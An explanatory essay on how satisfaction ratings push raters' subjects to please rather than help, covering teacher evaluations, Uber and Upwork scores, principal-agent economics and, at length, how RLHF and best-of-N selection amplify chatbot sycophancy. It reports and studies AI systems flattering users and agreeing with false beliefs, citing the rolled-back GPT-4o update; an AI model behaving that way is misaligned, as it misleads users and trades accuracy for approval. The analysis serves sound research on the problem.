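# Satisfaction ratings as an incentive for AI systems to please rather than help

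## What satisfaction ratings measure and how AI systems are trained on them

A satisfaction rating is a score, vote or thumbs-up that a person gives to show how much they liked a service. Universities collect these ratings from students, and ride-hailing companies collect them from passengers. Companies that build chatbots collect them from users and from people they pay to compare answers. Deans use the ratings when deciding whose contracts to renew, ride-hailing companies use them to remove drivers, and engineers use them to adjust a model so that it produces more of whatever scored well.

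A statistics teacher can raise her score on an end-of-term student questionnaire by explaining regression more clearly, and perhaps also by dropping the hardest topic and marking the final essays gently. A ride-hailing driver can earn five stars by arriving on time, or by speeding for a passenger who is about to miss a flight, though Uber tells passengers not to ask drivers to speed. A chatbot that receives a business plan with a mistake in the cash-flow table may get a thumbs-up for pointing out the mistake or for calling the plan brilliant.

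Pleasing means doing what raises the rating, while helping means improving the person's results or understanding. Ratings are useful because the same act often does both, as when a driver arrives on time. But a teacher can get a higher rating by marking gently without helping the student, and a blunt correction that does help can lower the rating.

Satisfaction ratings can be a poor measure of help partly because people give them too early. *How Do We Evaluate Teaching?*, a report on the American Association of University Professors' autumn 2014 survey of US faculty, reports that most student evaluations seem to take place in the last weeks of the semester. Nobody knows then whether students will be able to use what they learned in next year's course. Some respondents wanted evaluators to look at how students did in later courses and to ask former students. Users rate chatbots even sooner,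 often within seconds of the answer and before trying the advice.

The rater also sees only part of the work. The AAUP complains that students who rush through the form reduce months of planning to a few data points. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to grade the reply and judge it by what they can see. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chatbots, notes that users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they want quick answers.

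People may also dislike being corrected, even when they learn from it, as when a student hears that her argument fails. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". How often and how strongly this happens has to be measured. Economists also have formal models of how workers behave when an evaluator sees only part of their work.

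### What hangs on a rating

Student ratings of teachers feed into personnel decisions. *Uses of the Data*, a page in the handbook of Elon University in the US, lists decisions on tenure, promotion and continuance among their uses. The pressure is heaviest on staff without tenure or the prospect of it. Many respondents to the AAUP survey wrote that for these colleagues evaluations matter only when a contract comes up for renewal. 67 percent of respondents agreed that student evaluations push grades upward. That figure reflects the opinions of the 9,314 people who answered, out of roughly 140,000 who received the survey, and teachers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

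Ratings have more mechanical consequences for platform workers. Uber asks passengers to rate each trip from one to five stars and averages a driver's last 500 ratings. Uber's slide presentation *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023) gives the minimum average for Minneapolis–St Paul as 4.5, then the lowest in the country. Uber warns drivers who come near the minimum and suspends those who fall below it until they complete a quality course. If the average stays low after several more trips, Uber removes the driver permanently. A driver who received four stars from every passenger would therefore lose the account.

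Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, has an equivalent number called the Job Success Score. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*, it reflects client satisfaction, contract outcomes and long-term client relationships, and Upwork recalculates it daily. Freelancers with high scores appear higher in search results, while those below 79 percent can find it harder to get new projects.

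### How ratings reach a language model

Ratings affect a chatbot because developers use them to change the model itself in a late stage of training, not because it could lose a contract.

1. **Pre-training.** Developers train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The product can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a remark about the calendar for 2009.

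2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developers train the model to imitate example answers, which people or other models have written. After this it responds in the form of an answer.

3. **Collecting preference data.** People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better in the rater's eyes than the alternative on the screen. Some interfaces offer a scale that runs from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training.

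4. **Training a reward model.** This is a second model, which predicts from those records how highly a person would rate any given answer.

5. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward model built from human judgements.

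The fourth stage deserves a closer look, because it is where a person's liking becomes a number. The reward model assigns a score $r$ to each answer. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each recorded choice. The formula has no term for whether an answer was true or whether its advice worked. If raters tended to choose answers with correct derivations or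 answers that opened with a compliment, those features will raise the score.

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the chatbot's output drifts from the original model's. A weak penalty or long training lets the chatbot move further toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Optimisation pressure is the term for how strongly training or selection pushes a model toward highly scored answers.

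Developers don't always follow these five stages. Some skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. RLHF is also now only one part of what follows pre-training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that a program can check, which doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. AI systems also do some of the comparing that people used to do, in proportions that Lambert says are unknown for the latest models. OpenAI describes mixing several reward signals with different weights, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Thumbs-ups are therefore only part of what shapes a current chatbot. Developers choose how much weight to give to whether users like an answer, and outsiders rarely know what that weight is.

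### Where the ratings come from

"Human feedback" covers four rather different sources.

Paid annotators supply much of the preference data, and what they judge depends a good deal on their written instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two public datasets of this kind. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers in a project designed to study differences in values. Annotators who play the user, as in HH-RLHF, may respond to flattery much as a user would. Lambert notes that it is unresolved whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding agreement. Annotators are also sometimes asked to judge qualities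 other than helpfulness. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with annotators ranking answers by how engaging they were.

User reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, come from people with a real need, but they are sparse and a developer can't control who clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on heart reactions in a chat app. The researchers chose the heart because it was common enough, correlated with longer-term signs of satisfaction such as people returning to the app, and was easy to interpret. These reasons are sensible, but none of them shows whether the answer helped. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they made annotators' preferences the main reward. To select training examples, they used predictions of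 whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the reward itself for an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, and began withdrawing the update within days.

Public votes come from sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks one or declares a tie. The votes mainly serve to rank models. They can also affect how models are built, even if no one trains on them, because a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to build models that give the answers voters pick.

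In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users one of two whole versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta ran seven-day tests on eight successive versions of its chat characters, and seven of the eight raised engagement over the version they were tested against. Engagement measures behaviour and is not strictly a rating, but it fills the same role when a company uses it to decide what to release. A developer could still drift toward pleasing users without a reward model or any training on thumbs-up ratings, by repeatedly releasing whichever version users liked best.

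### Sycophancy

Researchers mostly call AI systems' tendency to please users sycophancy. In ordinary English the word implies a motive. The dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe insincere praise of powerful people, usually to gain something from them. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that this sense assumes human agency, so it fits a language model awkwardly. Sycophancy can be defined by behaviour to avoid this problem, as an AI system agreeing with or praising a user when correction or qualification is called for.

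Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. This is sycophantic agreement if the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. If it can't do the subtraction, it is just wrong. When the user instead writes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees, the user may be equally pleased, but the agreement is correct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic of this kind to compare sycophantic and correct agreement inside several models. The internal patterns for the two were almost identical in the early layers but had separated by the middle layers. Exaggerated praise of the user had its own pattern throughout. By adding or subtracting a pattern, the researchers could turn one behaviour up or down with little effect on the others, so a developer who stops a model from agreeing with false claims has not necessarily stopped it from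 flattering users.

Much of what people ask chatbots has no single right answer, so *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic, even without a factual error, when affirming the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image interferes with independent reasoning or appropriate correction. Under this definition, warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify by themselves. I would not count a kind reply to a grieving user, for example, because nothing there calls for correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise judge the user's claim before they judge the response, and they treat strong disagreement with a valid claim as a separate fault. This makes sycophancy harder to measure, since somebody has to decide what the situation called for, but a study that only counts how often a model agrees will overstate the problem.

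### Three questions for the evidence

The worry that ratings produce pleasing at the expense of helping contains three separate claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

Evidence that raters reward pleasing has to show that ratings rise with pleasing when the help stays the same. A correlation between teachers' ratings and the grades they give doesn't show this, because good teaching could raise both.

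Ratings can reward a behavior without causing the rated party to adopt it. Students might reward easy grades, for example, while a tenured professor with little to lose keeps grading as before. A person adapts by changing what they do once ratings begin to count, whereas an AI system adapts when training or selection on ratings changes the model's answers. Showing that change requires a comparison with a version that was not trained or selected on ratings.

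Adapting to ratings can be harmless, as when a driver starts offering bottled water. Testing whether it makes help worse requires a measure of help that doesn't itself depend on satisfaction, such as grades in a later course or the share of a model's answers that are correct.

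## Why a party judged by ratings may please rather than help

Someone whose pay depends on a score has a reason to raise it, but whether anyone else benefits depends on what raises the score. Economists treat this as a problem between a principal, such as an employer or a homeowner, and an agent whose work the principal only partly sees. In their models, the agent is a person who chooses how hard to work and on what. The mathematics of RLHF involves no such choice, but researchers proved a similar result for it in 2026 using a different method.

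### Jobs with several tasks

In most early models of incentive pay, the worker had a single task. The main drawback of paying for results in these models was that it exposed the worker to bad luck, and economists struggled to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker with several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples was a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drill students on whatever was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

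In the model, a teacher spends effort $t_1$ on basic skills and $t_2$ on thinking skills. The test score picks up only $t_1$, plus some random error. The school pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of $\alpha$ per point. The teacher adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her more than it brings in, and the school, knowing this, picks the best bonus:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

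$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each kind of effort gets harder for the teacher. A noisy score ($\sigma^2$) or a teacher who dislikes risk ($r$) lowers the bonus through the denominator. The important term is $C_{12}$, which measures how much harder extra effort on one task makes extra effort on the other. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus falls, possibly below zero. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, $C_{12}$ is negative and the case for a bonus gets stronger. So Holmstrom and Milgrom don't have a general argument against paying for test scores. Someone would have to find out whether drilling arithmetic takes time away from reasoning or makes reasoning easier to teach.

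Their extreme case is a building contractor. A homeowner can check whether the contractor finished on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. The contractor can shift hours freely between punctuality and the unmeasured work, and the job is worthless to the homeowner if no hours go to the unmeasured work. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on punctuality, because only those hours earn anything extra. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A fixed sum would get no work from a contractor who worked only for bonuses, so the result also assumes that people work willingly up to some limit without a bonus and, within that limit, divide their hours as the client wishes.

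A customer's star rating reflects courtesy and attention to detail, which the contract could not measure, so it could repair some of the damage done by a bonus for speed. The work at risk of neglect is then whatever the customer can't see, such as the wiring behind the plaster.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in fast-food chains. A franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. On their account, the company withholds the bonus so that managers don't neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The comparison is only suggestive, since people who buy a franchise may differ from those who take a salaried job. Where tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom would also give the easily measured ones to one worker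 with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker incentives.

### When the score rewards something harmful

In the contractor's case the harm comes from crowding out. Pleasing can also do harm directly, as when a teacher drops a topic that students dislike but need. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on a measure that differs from the principal's real objective generally fails to produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk, and that the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers. Risk is roughly how far luck moves the measure, and distortion is how far the measure rewards the wrong mix of effort. Gibbons's review of the field, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*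 (2001), uses the phrase "get what you pay for" for problems of this kind.

Collecting more ratings only reduces the effect of luck. Uber's 500-rating average smooths out a driver's luck, but if passengers reward speeding, it also rewards speeding more reliably.

A small example with invented numbers shows how distortion works. Suppose a tutor puts effort $s$ into substance and effort $p$ into pleasing. Her rating is $0.4s + 0.8p$. The student's benefit is $s - 0.6p$, so pleasing does some damage, perhaps because the tutor praises an essay that needs rewriting. Her effort costs her $(s^2 + p^2)/2$, and her employer pays her $w$ for each point of rating. She therefore maximises

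$$w(0.4s + 0.8p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s^2 + p^2).$$

An extra unit of substance adds $0.4w$ to her payoff and subtracts $s$, so she stops at $s = 0.4w$. By the same reasoning, she stops at $p = 0.8w$. The student's benefit is then $0.4w - 0.6 \times 0.8w = -0.08w$. If pleasing had a weight of 0.4 in the rating instead of 0.8, she would choose $p = 0.4w$, and the student's benefit would be $+0.16w$.

| Weight of pleasing in the rating | Reward $w$ | Substance $s$ | Pleasing $p$ | Rating | Student's benefit |
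|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.60 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | +0.16 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

With the 0.8 weight, doubling the reward doubles both the rating and the harm to the student. An employer who looked only at the ratings would think the scheme was working well. A visitor to the lessons might agree, because the tutor also puts more effort into substance than she did before. With the 0.4 weight, her flattery still hurts the student, but the extra substance outweighs it. The net effect changes from benefit to harm when the weight rises above two-thirds. Even with the 0.4 weight, the student's benefit minus the cost of the tutor's effort peaks at a reward of $w = 0.5$.

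In this example, an hour of pleasing doesn't make an hour of substance any harder. If both drew on the same limited hours, as in the contractor's case, the cost would be $(s + p)^2/2$ and the tutor would spend all her time on the better-paid activity. With the 0.8 weight, she would spend none on substance, and the student's benefit would fall to $-0.48w$.

Her conscience has the opposite effect. Suppose she values a unit of the student's benefit as much as a unit of her own pay, and effort has its original cost. Without any reward for ratings, she chooses $s = 1$ and no pleasing, for a benefit of 1. As the reward rises to 0.75, the benefit rises to 1.3, and she still doesn't flatter because her concern for the student outweighs what flattery would earn her. Above 0.75 she begins to flatter, and the benefit falls by 0.08 for each further unit of reward. A study of conscientious people under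 mild pressure could therefore find that ratings help, while a study of the same people with their jobs at stake finds that ratings do harm.

### Yes men

A rater can reward agreement without enjoying flattery. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on the supervisor's judgement to evaluate them. In his model, this incentive comes from the firm's need to motivate workers.

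*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the paper, explains the basic set-up. A boss has a rough estimate of a number he needs to know, such as the best value for a design parameter, and an employee can get a better estimate by working at it. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only compare the employee's report with his own estimate and pay more when the two are close. This encourages honest work as long as the boss's estimate stays secret, because the employee's best way to match it is to estimate the true value. But she can also put effort into finding out what the boss thinks.

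Suppose an engineer's tests point to a safe load of 14 tonnes, and her pay falls with the square of the distance between her report and her boss's private estimate. Her best strategy is to report what she expects his estimate to be. If she knows nothing about his view, her tests lead her to expect something near 14, so she reports 14. If a colleague tells her that the boss believes it is 10, she reports 10, and her report only repeats his own opinion to him. This can happen even if the boss isn't vain. Likewise, a student who marks a lecturer down for contradicting a common misconception may be sincere.

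According to Prendergast, a firm may do better to give up incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. The blog post objects that real bosses who surround themselves with yes men usually make their opinions plain, which in the model would leave the employee no reason to do the work. It suggests that such bosses may be displaying dominance, or may have bosses of their own who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection is weaker for customers, who seldom think about incentives when they ask for help. A person may tell a chatbot what he thinks the answer is before it starts work, and then rate the reply.

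Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that firms don't have to trade effort against honesty, because a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can bring about both. Their result implies that the problem lies in how incentives are designed, though a five-star scale is far simpler than an optimal contract. Competition among workers doesn't necessarily help. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled employees who gather private information for an investment decision and whose pay depends on how they rank against each other. The competition can push them toward decisions that agree too closely with preconceived notions, and paying each employee under an individual contract eases the problem. Arena's votes also rank competitors, although they don't involve contracts.

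A field experiment in China offers evidence that workers adapt to whoever judges them. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) worked with two provincial governments and 3,785 junior civil servants, each of whom had two supervisors. The researchers randomly picked one supervisor as the evaluator whose opinion would count for promotion. Some civil servants learned who it was at the start of the year, and others only at the end. Those who knew from the start tried to influence that supervisor, partly by shifting effort to tasks that he or she cared about and could observe. Keeping the evaluator's identity secret reduced this and improved their work. However, these supervisors had power over the civil servants' careers, and a single passenger or student has much less power over the person they rate.

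### Professors who grade their raters

Unlike drivers and freelancers, professors grade the people who rate them, which gives them another way to raise their ratings. *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives* (Kotchen and Love, 2004) models this situation. In the model, a student divides time between studying and everything else, and studies less when the course's average grade rises because the same grade then takes less work. The professor sets the average grade and divides time between preparing classes and doing research. Better preparation and higher grades both improve student evaluations, but raising grades is easier because it takes no time away from research. The main restraint on lenient grading is the professor's concern for whether students study.

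In the simplest version, let $a$ be the weight the university puts on student evaluations and $b$ the weight it puts on research. All three outcomes run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{average grade} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+1}, \quad \text{preparation} = \frac{a+1}{a+b+1}, \quad \text{study time} = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the average grade and preparation are both 0.67 and study time is 0.33. If the university triples the weight on evaluations, grades and preparation both rise to 0.80, while study time drops to 0.20. The evaluation score, which in this version is the grade plus preparation minus one, rises from 0.33 to 0.60. A dean would see ratings nearly double and professors preparing a fifth more, although students would be studying two-fifths less. Tripling the weight on research also raises grades to 0.80 and cuts study time to 0.20, but preparation falls to 0.40.

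In the general version, putting more weight on evaluations can even reduce preparation if each further rise in grades discourages studying less than the one before. The professor then has less and less reason to hold grades down, so he raises them a long way and relies on the resulting goodwill while shifting time from preparation to research. Kotchen and Love concede that this is an extreme case, but in their model more weight on evaluations always raises grades and reduces studying unless the university fixes the average grade. With a binding ceiling on grades, professors can raise their evaluations only by preparing more, and study time doesn't change.

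Kotchen and Love use study time as a proxy for how much students learn, and their model doesn't account for a well-prepared class teaching more per hour of study. Someone who thinks good preparation makes up for lost study time could accept every equation and still favour student evaluations. Kotchen and Love also assume, based on earlier studies, that lenient grading raises ratings.

Their check against real data is loose. They note that average grades from 1997 to 1999 were higher at institutions such as Brown (3.47 out of 4) and Harvard (3.40), where they think expectations for teaching and research are both high, than at universities such as Alabama (2.74). But selective universities also admit students with better school records, which could also explain the higher grades. Georgia Tech, which is highly ranked but had an average of only 2.82, fits the theory only if we also assume that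 grants replace student evaluations in promotion decisions at technical schools. A better test would follow the same professors before and after tenure. Under the model, if the university's expectations had been driving a professor's behaviour and tenure relaxes them, the professor should grade more strictly afterwards and students should study more.

### How training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training a chatbot on people's preferences can make it agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that he thinks it does. An answer either agrees with the belief ($A = 1$) or doesn't ($A = 0$).

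They start with a base model, here meaning the chatbot as it stands before reinforcement learning. If training balanced reward perfectly against the penalty for drifting from this model, it would multiply the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with the answer's reward $r$, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

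Here $\pi$ stands for the probability of an answer, $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. From this formula they prove the covariance theorem:

$$\text{change in the rate of agreement} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when, among the base model's answers, the agreeing ones tend to have larger reward factors. Since $Z$ is always positive, agreement rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. When $\beta$ is small, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

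Suppose the base model agrees with a certain false belief 30 percent of the time. Raters who see an agreeing answer beside a correcting one prefer the agreeing answer about 60–40. Under the Bradley–Terry model this split corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, let all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4\beta}$:

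$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{0.3\, e^{0.4\beta}}{0.3\, e^{0.4\beta} + 0.7}$$

The model agrees about 39 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 76 percent at $\beta = 5$. If raters instead prefer the correction by the same margin, agreement falls to about 22 percent at $\beta = 1$ and 5 percent at $\beta = 5$.

The chatbot agrees 76 percent of the time even though only 60 percent of raters preferred the agreeing answer, because the training goal doesn't require it to match the raters' split. At $\beta = 10$ it would agree 96 percent of the time. If the majority preferred corrections instead, the chatbot would almost always correct the user, which is why RLHF can also make a model more truthful.

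The change in agreement also depends on $q$, the base model's rate of agreement. When there are only two kinds of answer, the change is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude from this that confidence in the right answer practically removes the effect. Their conclusion holds best when $\beta$ is small. With the same 0.4 gap, a model that starts at 1 percent agreement reaches only about 1.5 percent at $\beta = 1$, but about 7 percent at $\beta = 5$.

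### From raters' choices to the reward gap

In this theory, the reward gap comes from the raters. The calculation uses only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. They prove that this average equals the mean reward gap if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited. In the worked case, raters prefer the agreeing answer 60–40 in every mixed pair, so the average is the same 0.4.

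Real preferences never fit the formula exactly, so they also calculate how much bias guarantees a positive gap when the fit is imperfect. If every true and predicted preference lies between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model is wrong by two percentage points on average, the bias has to exceed about 0.22. A 60–40 preference for agreement is large enough, but a 55–45 preference, at 0.20, falls just short, so the gap could be positive or negative.

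Raters may prefer whichever answer supports the user's view, so an answer backing gun control wins when the user favours it and loses when the user opposes it. Balancing the political views in a dataset therefore doesn't remove this bias. Raters who share the user's misconception produce the same bias while sincerely choosing the answer they think is right, much like Prendergast's boss. For that reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to other people's prompts would reward agreement less than people who label answers to their own.

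Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose they beat corrections 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so grovelling that it loses 99 to 1. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.1, because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. Very light training on this reward would therefore make the system agree less.

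Heavier training on the same rewards would raise the rate of agreement. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.1, the grovelling answers are too improbable to have much effect, while the mildly agreeable ones keep becoming more likely. At $\beta = 1$, a model that began at 30 percent agreement would reach about 37 percent. Users would see fewer embarrassing answers but more agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, in which agreement has the higher average reward but strong training pressure favours a few superb corrections. The gap in mean reward therefore reliably predicts the effect of training only when pressure is light, and outsiders seldom know how much pressure a company has applied.

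### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can use a reward model without retraining the chatbot at all. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this method:

$$\text{change in the rate of agreement} = N \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

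$U$ is the answer's rank by reward, measured as the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. The formula uses only this rank, so it doesn't matter how much higher one answer scores than another. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly above every correction, the user would get a correction only when all $N$ drafts were corrections. If 30 percent of the base model's answers agreed with the user, the user would get an agreeing answer $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51 percent, of the time with two drafts and 76 percent of the time with four. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, so agreement increases by less.

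### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three openly available reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from an existing test set of factual questions in which the user makes a mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a chatbot write 64 answers with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. The reward models scored all 128 answers.

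The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot's first answer than when the user suggested one, and about the same for the small and large reward models. The reward models mostly scored the correction higher on the remaining prompts, so these figures don't support a claim that raters generally prefer agreement to truth. Still, a reward model that scores the error higher on a third of such questions is a poor guide to accuracy.

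The gap also predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different chatbot's answers. As $N$ increased, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative one. Because the gap had been measured on another chatbot's answers, this result didn't just restate the same scores. But the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers, so the test shows that a reward model's leanings carry over from one chatbot's answers to another's, not where those leanings came from.

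They also found that a version of the chatbot was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before. This is weaker evidence because it rests on one pair of models. It also needs explaining, because most prompts had a negative gap. Either the positive gaps had more effect than the negative ones, or the reward used in that training favored agreement more than the rewards they measured.

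The researchers acknowledge a weakness in how they measured the gap. The instruction to support the user may have produced more assertive or encouraging prose, which a reward model may score highly whatever position it takes. They didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. At least one of their prompts asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct. No person rated these answers, so the results reflect human ratings only through what the three reward models had learned from older data.

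### A worker who chooses and a model that training shapes

The tutor's pay rate $w$ and the training pressure $\beta$ both set how strongly the score affects behavior, while the raters largely determine the direction of that effect. The tutor's burden of effort corresponds to the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point.

Both kinds of theory simplify a great deal. In the economists' models, workers know what raises their score and choose the best response, but real teachers may misjudge what students want or never read the forms. All of these models keep the raters' standards fixed, so none covers rating inflation. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and they treat every prompt separately. An actual network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from one can affect its responses to others. If a reward favours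 agreement on a third of prompts, the theorems don't show whether the network would learn a general habit of agreeing from those prompts or a general habit of correcting from the larger number that reward correction.

A worker also has motives of her own and can decide that a good rating isn't worth misleading a student, as the conscientious tutor did at low values of $w$. The chatbot in the theorems has no such motives. Unless the developer adds something like a penalty for agreement, only the drift penalty restrains it, and that penalty treats a move toward flattery and a move toward accuracy alike. But a worker can invent a new way to please as soon as it would be rewarded. In the theorems, training only changes how often the chatbot gives answers it could already have given, so a kind of flattery that starts with zero probability can never appear.

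The most important practical difference is that the chatbot's behavior persists after the ratings stop. A professor who graded gently to protect her contract can grade strictly the term after she gets tenure. But training changes the chatbot's parameters, so if a company removes the thumbs-up button, the chatbot will agree just as often until someone retrains or replaces it. The people at the company do make choices, however, so the economists' models apply to them quite directly. An engineering team whose managers judge it by user ratings has to divide limited hours between making answers more accurate and making them more likeable, and users can judge only likeability at a glance.

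## Ratings compared with measured learning and service quality

To tell whether student evaluations reward helping, researchers need to know how much students learned, which is hard to measure fairly. Keen students may choose the teachers with the best reputations, so a teacher can have good results without having caused them. A professor who marks her own students can produce good grades by marking leniently. Researchers have come closest to solving these problems at two US military academies and an Italian university, where administrators assigned students to teachers at random and the students later had to take courses that built on the first ones.

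### Following students into later courses

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2007) used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar placed students in sections of about 20, and they couldn't choose their professors in required courses. Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus because grading leniency could hardly affect the results there. All the professors used the same syllabus and exams, and they set no quizzes or assignments of their own. One professor marked the first exam question for every student, and another marked the second. Even students who planned to major in the humanities then had to take more mathematics and engineering, so the later results still included weak students whom a bad calculus teacher had put off the subject.

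Carrell and West estimated how much better each professor's students did than their test scores and backgrounds predicted, with separate estimates for calculus and for the later courses that required it. A professor one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five-sixths of her colleagues) raised her students' calculus results by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or 0.6 percent of the final mark. The differences between professors were about as large in the later courses.

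Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised calculus results and lower ratings to those who raised later results. Their ratings of how effectively the instructor had helped them learn had a correlation of +0.36 with the professor's effect on calculus results and −0.31 with the professor's effect on later ones. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. All six evaluation questions that Carrell and West reported showed the same pattern. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus results.

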